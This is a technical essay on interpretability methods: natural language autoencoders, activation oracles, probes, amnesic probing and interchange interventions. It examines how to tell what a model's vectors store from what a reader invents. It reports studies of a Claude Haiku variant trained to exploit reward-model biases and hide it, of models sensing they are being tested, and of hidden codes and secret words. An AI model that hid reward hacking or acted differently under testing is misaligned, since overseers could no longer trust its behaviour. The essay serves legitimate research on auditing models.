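Šekrst and Geld are right about what the score can certify, but they go too far when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to characterizing clauses. They accept in a footnote that such words can change the reconstruction. A model that is about to soften bad news may have a different vector from one that is copying out an apology. If so, a true description of the model's purpose could help the reconstructor distinguish the two cases.

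The distinction matters most when researchers use NLAs to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested. According to Anthropic, explanations indicated this suspicion on 26 per cent of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. A transcript counted if the explanation for any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. That rule inflates the percentages, but it was applied to both groups, so the difference between them is informative.

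Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that more realistic test prompts tended to lower the rate, and that steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test moved the rate in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but point out that it could represent the format of a benchmark, or how artificial a prompt looks, and respond to these changes in the same way. The verbalizer's description of the state as a belief about being tested would then be a characterizing claim that none of these experiments checks.

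### How much do single claims matter?

Dingeto repeated the claim-by-claim test on a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The NLA's explanations of ordinary web text scored 0.84, but altering a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 claims. The figure was 4.2 per cent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 per cent with a threshold of 0.10.

The other 98 per cent of the claims are not necessarily false. A true claim can be redundant, as Mia's name was, or take up too little of the vector to matter. Dingeto calls the 2 per cent a lower bound, partly because a related check detected a topic only 28 per cent of the time, even though the vector was known to encode it. The test also depends on edits that change only the claim. The first editing model often rewrote surrounding text too, which made the share of claims that mattered look about seven times larger.

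Further changes to the explanations showed what the reconstructor was using.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.84 |
| paraphrase | 0.75 |
| words in random order | 0.32 |
| content words masked | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text. Linear probes supported this, since they recovered specific facts from the vectors only about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. Dingeto thinks the specific facts are largely absent from the vectors, but the results show only that linear probes can't extract them well.

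In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor on 40 conversations, each time comparing the right explanation with eight explanations of vectors from other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons. When it was compared with fluent versions of itself in which one claim was false, it won only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

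With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is compatible with chance. The design also treats the verbalizer's original explanation as true, but if that explanation already contains several false details, one more may be hard to detect for that reason alone. Still, the contrast with 320 out of 320 is large, as one would expect from a score that rewards identification. Denamganaï found no sign of private codes in this NLA, because the reconstructions barely changed when an uninvolved model reworded the explanations.

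Researchers tested how far the reconstruction score and the truth of the text can diverge by changing the summaries used in the warm start of an NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. When Claude ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every vector takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information.

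False statements that varied with the text were a different matter. In another run, Claude wrote summaries that were meant to be entirely false.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| false summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA finished with nearly the same score as the first but made less than a tenth as many true claims. In the ordinary run, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, while reconstruction improved.

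The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of what it needed. Both NLAs were also far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of about 0.61. The judges and models differed, so the accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, but FVE is still a poor predictor of which NLA makes more true claims.

### Training the inspected model

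Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer directly for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward went up, but the independent claim-by-claim test showed no improvement, because the verbalizer had mostly learned to package its sentences differently. His alternative, RECAP, changes the inspected model. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from the vector at one layer, and the model's total loss becomes

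$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}.$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly the model has to keep those facts linearly readable.

For the story about Mia, a new verbalizer trained on such a model correctly wrote that she was in the forest with a compass. Altering the forest, the compass or her name now lowered the score by about a third. The verbalizer still invented the ending, with an acorn in place of the bead, but altering the acorn did not change the score. Private codes appeared in all five standard runs on synthetic text and in none of the five RECAP runs.

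The gains were smaller on Pythia-160M, a model pretrained on real text. With 64 chosen words, 44 per cent of the words the verbalizer stated were true, compared with 6 per cent without RECAP. A fresh probe on the same vectors was much more reliable, ranking true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto therefore recommends checking the verbalizer's claims with a probe.

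He also tested the probe by replacing a true word with a false one chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. This choice removed about 87 per cent of the penalty that a random false word would have caused. The probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.95, while the probe for the ordinary model did no better than chance.

RECAP can't reveal what an existing model stored, because the chosen facts stay readable only as a result of the extra training. Once the classifiers are removed, most of the benefit disappears within a few hundred steps of further training. Patching the vectors also barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model may not use the facts even when they are readable.

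### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that the text is true. They advise reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming anything important by other means. The criticisms above mostly concern single claims, so they leave much of this practice intact. For example, an explanation that gets a king's name wrong can still be right that the model is processing Korean history.

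Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Those examples support the hypothesis even if the explanations were unreliable in other respects.

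They also tested NLAs in an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

That helps an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about the vectors. The researchers built the verbalizer from the altered Haiku, which had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of these biases. When an explanation named the study, the information may therefore have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the vector, as with the oracles on censored topics.

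The secret words of the Taboo models allow a stricter test. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's vectors from each Taboo model's and gave the differences to NLAs. The NLAs' explanations revealed the secret word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results even for Taboo models left out of that training, so the verbalizer could not simply have memorised their words.

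## Which tests separate what was stored from what was added?

Controls on the reading run can show that the decoded text depends on the vector, and stricter controls can show that the information was in the vector before the patch. To test whether the inspected model used that information, researchers have to change the vector in the original run and see whether the model's own output changes.

### A doctor or a nurse

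In a hypothetical test, researchers have 1,000 conversations between a chat model and its users, of whom 450 are doctors, 500 are nurses and 50 have other jobs. No user states an occupation, but many messages contain clues, such as a mention of a ward round. For each conversation, the researchers take the vector at the last token of the user's message and patch it into a fixed target prompt that asks for the user's occupation. In one conversation, the reading model writes that the inspected model represents the user as a doctor. To judge how much this answer shows about what the inspected model stored, the researchers measure how often the reading model names the right occupation under four conditions.

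| What the reading model receives | Right occupation |
|---|---|
| vector from the same conversation | 70% |
| no vector | 45% |
| vector from another conversation | 46% |
| text of the conversation, no vector | 68% |

With only the bare placeholder, the reading model always answers "doctor", which is right for the 450 doctors. A single output of "doctor" is therefore weak evidence of what the vector contains. Across all conversations, the vector raises accuracy by 25 points. This slightly overstates the vector's contribution. Always answering "nurse" would score 50 per cent, so 20 points is a fairer estimate.

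*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends a run without vectors as a standard check. But a reading model trained with vectors may behave oddly without them, so the average of many vectors may be a better substitute than an empty placeholder.

The run without a vector doesn't rule out that any vector would have helped, for instance by signalling to the reading model that the question is about a person. A vector from another conversation would give the same signal, but it scores only 46 per cent, so the gain must come from something specific to each conversation's vector. This control needs no extra runs here because the target prompt is always the same. The researchers can score each existing answer against a different conversation. If the target prompt changes from item to item, for example because it lists different candidate answers, they have to repeat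 the runs.

The source of a mismatched vector determines what it can rule out. Two random conversations differ in topic, length and tone, so the reading model's output could depend on anything that tends to go with being a doctor. A closer comparison would use the same message with "ward round" replaced by a neutral phrase. For BALOR, the right comparison would likewise have been a vector from a plain "broccoli".

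Mismatched vectors also provide a zero point for scores that have no obvious chance level. To score reconstructions, Dingeto calculates the average cosine similarity between reconstructed vectors and vectors they don't belong to. With this average as the floor, the rescaled score for a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h},h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

With a floor of 0.6, a cosine similarity of 0.8 counts as only 0.5.

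### What the conversation gives away

A reader given the conversation itself is right 68 per cent of the time, 2 points less than a reader given the vector. That difference would be about one standard error if the results came from two independent samples of 1,000. But both readers are tested on the same conversations, so a better test looks only at those where exactly one reader is right. Li and colleagues used such a test, McNemar's, for their comparisons with text-only readers.

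Given the 68 per cent, the researchers can't conclude that the inspected model had worked out the user's occupation. The vector may convey only "ward round", with the reading model inferring the occupation from that. They also can't rule out that the inspected model had worked it out. If it can infer the occupation from the text, it may well have done so before they took the vector.

The averages also don't show how often the two readers agree. The reading model could be right from the vector and wrong from the text in as few as 20 conversations or as many as 320. If the number is close to 320, the vectors and the text lead to different answers in many conversations despite the similar totals, and those conversations are worth examining.

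For a fair comparison, the text reader needs the same training as the vector reader, and it should see the text only up to the token that supplied the vector. Li and colleagues met the first requirement by training one copy of Llama on the LatentQA questions with source text in place of vectors. Scoring can also distort the comparison, since some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the scores for "Yes" and "No", a measure they found also depends less on the question's wording.

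Another problem is that all four percentages measure agreement with the users' real occupations, while the decoded sentence was about the occupation the inspected model assigns to the user. The most informative conversations are those in which the two occupations differ, such as one where the inspected model treats a nurse as a doctor.

Li and colleagues suggest a related design for future work, which is to collect inputs to which the inspected model and the reading model respond differently, then check whether the vectors change the reading model's response. Suppose the reading model answers "nurse" when given the text and "doctor" when given the vector, and the inspected model also answers "doctor". If this happens consistently, and not with mismatched vectors, text inversion is a poor explanation.

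### Taking the answer away from the reading model

The cleanest way to rule out the reading model's knowledge as the source of an answer is to use a reading model that lacks the fact, as with the secret words in Taboo. In the doctor case, researchers could fine-tune the inspected model to treat users whose account numbers start with 7 as doctors. A reading model without this training won't have learned to connect these numbers with medicine. If it answers "doctor" more often for these users than for others, the inspected model must have added the association to the vector. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the inspected model may not have retrieved the association at that token, or the reading model may be unable to read it.

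For most facts, researchers can't find a reading model that lacks the fact but is otherwise capable, so they can limit what the model computes instead. *Pareto Probing* (2020) explains that researchers usually prefer simple probes because a complex one may have learned the task itself. It argues for considering accuracy and complexity together, because a probe can do well on either one alone without revealing much.

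If a linear probe can separate doctors from nurses, the distinction is available in the vector in a fairly simple form. But the probe may have learned from its training examples to associate ward rounds with doctors. Control tasks detect memorised labels, and testing the probe on conversations with clues absent from its training data would check for this learned association.

A second reader can also reveal information that the first one misses. Dingeto distinguishes a storage gap, where the vector lacks the information, from a readout gap, where the vector has it but the verbalizer doesn't express it. In a synthetic marketplace scenario, probes could recover some details with 55 to 72 per cent accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. The verbalizer's output alone would therefore have understated what the vectors contained.

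Replacing the reconstructor can also expose private codes. In Dingeto's synthetic experiments, the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer depended on the coded claims in 53 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 8 to 23 per cent for one trained separately. True claims remained important to both, so the separately trained reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reconstruction.

Patching into a later target layer also limits the computation after the patch, but if decoding then fails, the cause may only be a mismatch between the vector and the layer.

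Researchers could also block recall in the reading run. Suppose they want to know whether the vector for "Japan" already contains the yen. They could switch off MLP blocks in the reading model until it no longer answers "yen" when the target prompt contains the word "Japan". Then they would patch in the vector with those blocks still off. If the model now answers "yen", the vector has supplied something that the word alone could not.

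Single-token names are best, because a damaged model might fail on "United States" only because it can't combine the two words, and a vector that identified the country would then appear to contain its currency. Researchers also need to account for the facts stored in attention heads, and for the finding that most facts Hochman and colleagues tested had at least one alternative set of layers that could retrieve them. The check with the word "Japan" addresses both problems reasonably well, as long as the vector doesn't enter above the layers that researchers have switched off.

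The any-layer rule discussed earlier could undermine all these comparisons. If the 70 per cent in the doctor case came from counting a success at any of 32 layers, while the 45 per cent came from one run, the difference would mean very little. The researchers should fix the target layer in advance or give the controls the same number of attempts.

### How far a decoded sentence should change our minds

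Let $F$ be the claim that the vector stored "doctor" in a readily readable form before the patch, and let $T$ be the appearance of "doctor" in the decoded text. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(F \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(T \mid F)\,P(F) + P(T \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}.$$

Suppose we start with a 30 per cent probability that the occupation was stored. Suppose also that "doctor" appears in the decoded text in 80 per cent of cases where it was stored and in 60 per cent of cases where it wasn't, because the reading model often infers the occupation itself. Reading "doctor" then raises the probability only slightly, to $0.24/(0.24+0.42)$, or about 36 per cent.

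Now suppose that controls reduce the 60 per cent to 10 per cent. The probability rises to $0.24/(0.24+0.07)$, or about 77 per cent.

| Text appears if stored | Text appears if not stored | Probability that the fact was stored |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% |
| 40% | 10% | 63% |

The last row is included because a control can also suppress correct readings. For example, a weaker reader will miss some facts that the vector contains. The result is still much better than having no control, because the ratio between the first two columns is what matters.

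Running a control doesn't alone lower the 60 per cent. In the doctor case, the text-only result of 68 per cent is a reason to think the false-alarm rate is high. To reduce that rate, the researchers need a test in which the other explanations would fail, such as the one with account numbers.

Sampling the same reading model repeatedly doesn't help much either. If ten answers of "doctor" were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 80 to 60, they would raise the probability from 30 to about 88 per cent. But a reading model that infers "doctor" from a ward round will probably do so in most of the ten answers, so together they provide little more evidence than one answer.

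### Swapping vectors in the original run

None of these tests shows that the inspected model used the occupation. The simplest test of use is an interchange intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves an internal vector, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the corresponding vector with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the vector matters for recalling the location.

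Unlike a Patchscope's target prompt, the second prompt here is an ordinary task for the inspected model, so no reading model could add a description.

For the doctor case, researchers could write two versions of a message that differ only in the clue, so that the inspected model gives technical dosing advice in reply to one and simple advice in reply to the other. If swapping the vector also swaps the style of the reply, something in the vector influences that style. The influence could still come from the words "ward round" rather than the occupation, just as a vector that stores only a country can change the answer about its capital. To test this, the researchers could also swap vectors between messages from two doctors who gave different clues. If the model uses the occupation, the reply should stay technical.

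A swap can also have no effect even though the model uses the information. Later tokens may get the clue directly from the original message through attention. Makelov and colleagues also mention earlier work in which normally inactive parts of a model took over when researchers changed another part.

To be more specific about what they are swapping, researchers can replace only part of the vector. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the vectors from the two prompts. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

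$$h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was in B. Researchers often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction until the swap produces the answers they predicted. They then report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

### Removing a property

Another test is to remove the property from the vector and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe with weights $W$ to predict a property such as part of speech, then projected the vectors with a matrix $P$ such that

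$$W P h = 0.$$

This probe can no longer distinguish the classes, but another one might. They therefore trained a new probe on the projected vectors, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do meaningfully better than always guessing the most common class.

Any damage to a vector can make a model worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They then gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer to see whether the missing property explained the drop in performance. The task was to predict each word of a sentence from BERT's last-layer vectors. In the experiment below, the input still included the word, so the intact model got about 94 per cent right.

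| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| part of speech, detailed | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| part of speech, broad | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| type of named entity | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| end of a phrase | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

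Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but BERT apparently didn't need this information to turn its last-layer vectors into words, because removing it didn't make its predictions worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the effect of removal. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in other conditions, since its predictions got somewhat worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the words from it and removed the boundaries from middle layers instead.

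The result for grammatical relations is less impressive than it looks, because Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three of the properties and compares the original method with two more precise ones. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table shows the percentage of words BERT got right, with the result for random directions in brackets.

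| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, detailed | Part of speech, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeated probes | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With repeated probes, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those two results aren't evidence that BERT uses those properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage. BERT seems to use all three properties, but the losses are much smaller than the original experiment suggested.

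All these methods remove only linear information, as Elazar and colleagues stress. When they removed the broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of it. In the doctor case, removing the occupation from one vector might achieve even less, because the inspected model could recompute it at later tokens from the original message. So even if the removal has no effect, the model may still have used the user's occupation.

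### Decodable without being needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because the tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with about 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. In one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.8 per cent after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9 per cent after training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

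Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were trained earlier on other text. In a separate comparison on the ordinary data, starting the same type of network from random word vectors lowered accuracy on tense from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, but didn't remove the effect completely. Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks can encode a property well above chance even when that property is random noise with respect to the task.

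The networks in this experiment were much simpler than a current language model, which has probably needed almost every common property for some prediction during training. The experiment is still a reason for caution about individual prompts, because the user's occupation could have been useful for some predictions in training without influencing this particular reply.

### When an intervention misleads

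A successful swap isn't conclusive evidence of use either, particularly when researchers have searched for the direction to swap. Makelov and colleagues show how a search can find a direction that changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second would change the answer, but is always zero in ordinary runs. The vectors are then $h_A = (1,0)$ and $h_B = (-1,0)$. Patching along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

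$$(-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer changes. The swap appears to succeed, although neither coordinate determines the answer in an ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2's MLP blocks. In one of their tasks, the model reads that Mary and John are at a store and John hands over milk, and it must name Mary as the recipient. The paper argues that the illusion is likely to be common inside MLP blocks but less so in the vectors passed from one layer to the next, which are the ones a Patchscope reads. Replacing a whole vector also avoids the particular problem in the example, because the model itself produced the replacement for another prompt.

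Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the next step and checks whether the swap still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, in which one unit clearly determines the output. Swapping that unit should change the output from 1 to 5, but after the removal the output is only 1.8. The test therefore flags as illusory a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

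They also point out that the swaps in GPT-2's MLP blocks produced the expected name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the swap changed the difference between the two names' scores, which can change even when the answer stays the same.

The objections weaken both the test and the evidence that the problem is common, but the arithmetic above still holds. Wu and colleagues would call the result a discovery about distributed representations. But a vector like $(0,1)$ is poor evidence of what the model did in its original run, because the model never produces it.

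Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including DAS, produce vectors outside the model's normal range. Even swapping one coordinate between two normal vectors can do this. For example, if the normal vectors fill a disc of radius $r$, a swap can produce a vector at distance $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. Whether a divergence is harmless can depend on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still affect what an intermediate layer does.

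In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers could tell what was stored from what was added. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed exactly which swaps depended on them. The usual safeguard is to measure how far the patched vector lies from normal ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the nearest-neighbour version of this check had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal vectors than genuine swaps were.

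Liu and Chen's alternative forces neurons downstream of the swap back into the range they show in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. If "she" led "he" by 4 points and now leads by 1, three quarters of the lead depended on activity outside that range. This worked well (AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00) when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

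DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when it trained on models with pathways that individual neurons could reveal, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes came mainly from those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen 2.5 7B, when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the directions the model seemed to use, about 30 per cent of the method's successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity. Such dependence therefore seems rare in ordinary use, though the check misses unusual combinations.

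### Matching the claim to the tests

The last column below applies each wording to the doctor case, on the assumption that the researchers fixed the layers in advance.

| Claim | Tests it needs | Doctor case |
|---|---|---|
| "decodable by this reader" | no vector; a vector from another prompt; layers fixed in advance, or the same number of attempts for the controls | supported: 70% against 45% and 46% |
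| "present before the patch" | the tests above; a reading model that lacks the fact, or a weaker reader or later target layer together with blocked recall; the source text alone, if the model is supposed to have inferred the fact | open: the text alone gives 68% |
| "used by the model" | evidence that the property is decodable; a swap between source prompts that differ only in this property; removal of the property compared with random removal; a check for unusual activity after the intervention | untested: nobody changed the original run |
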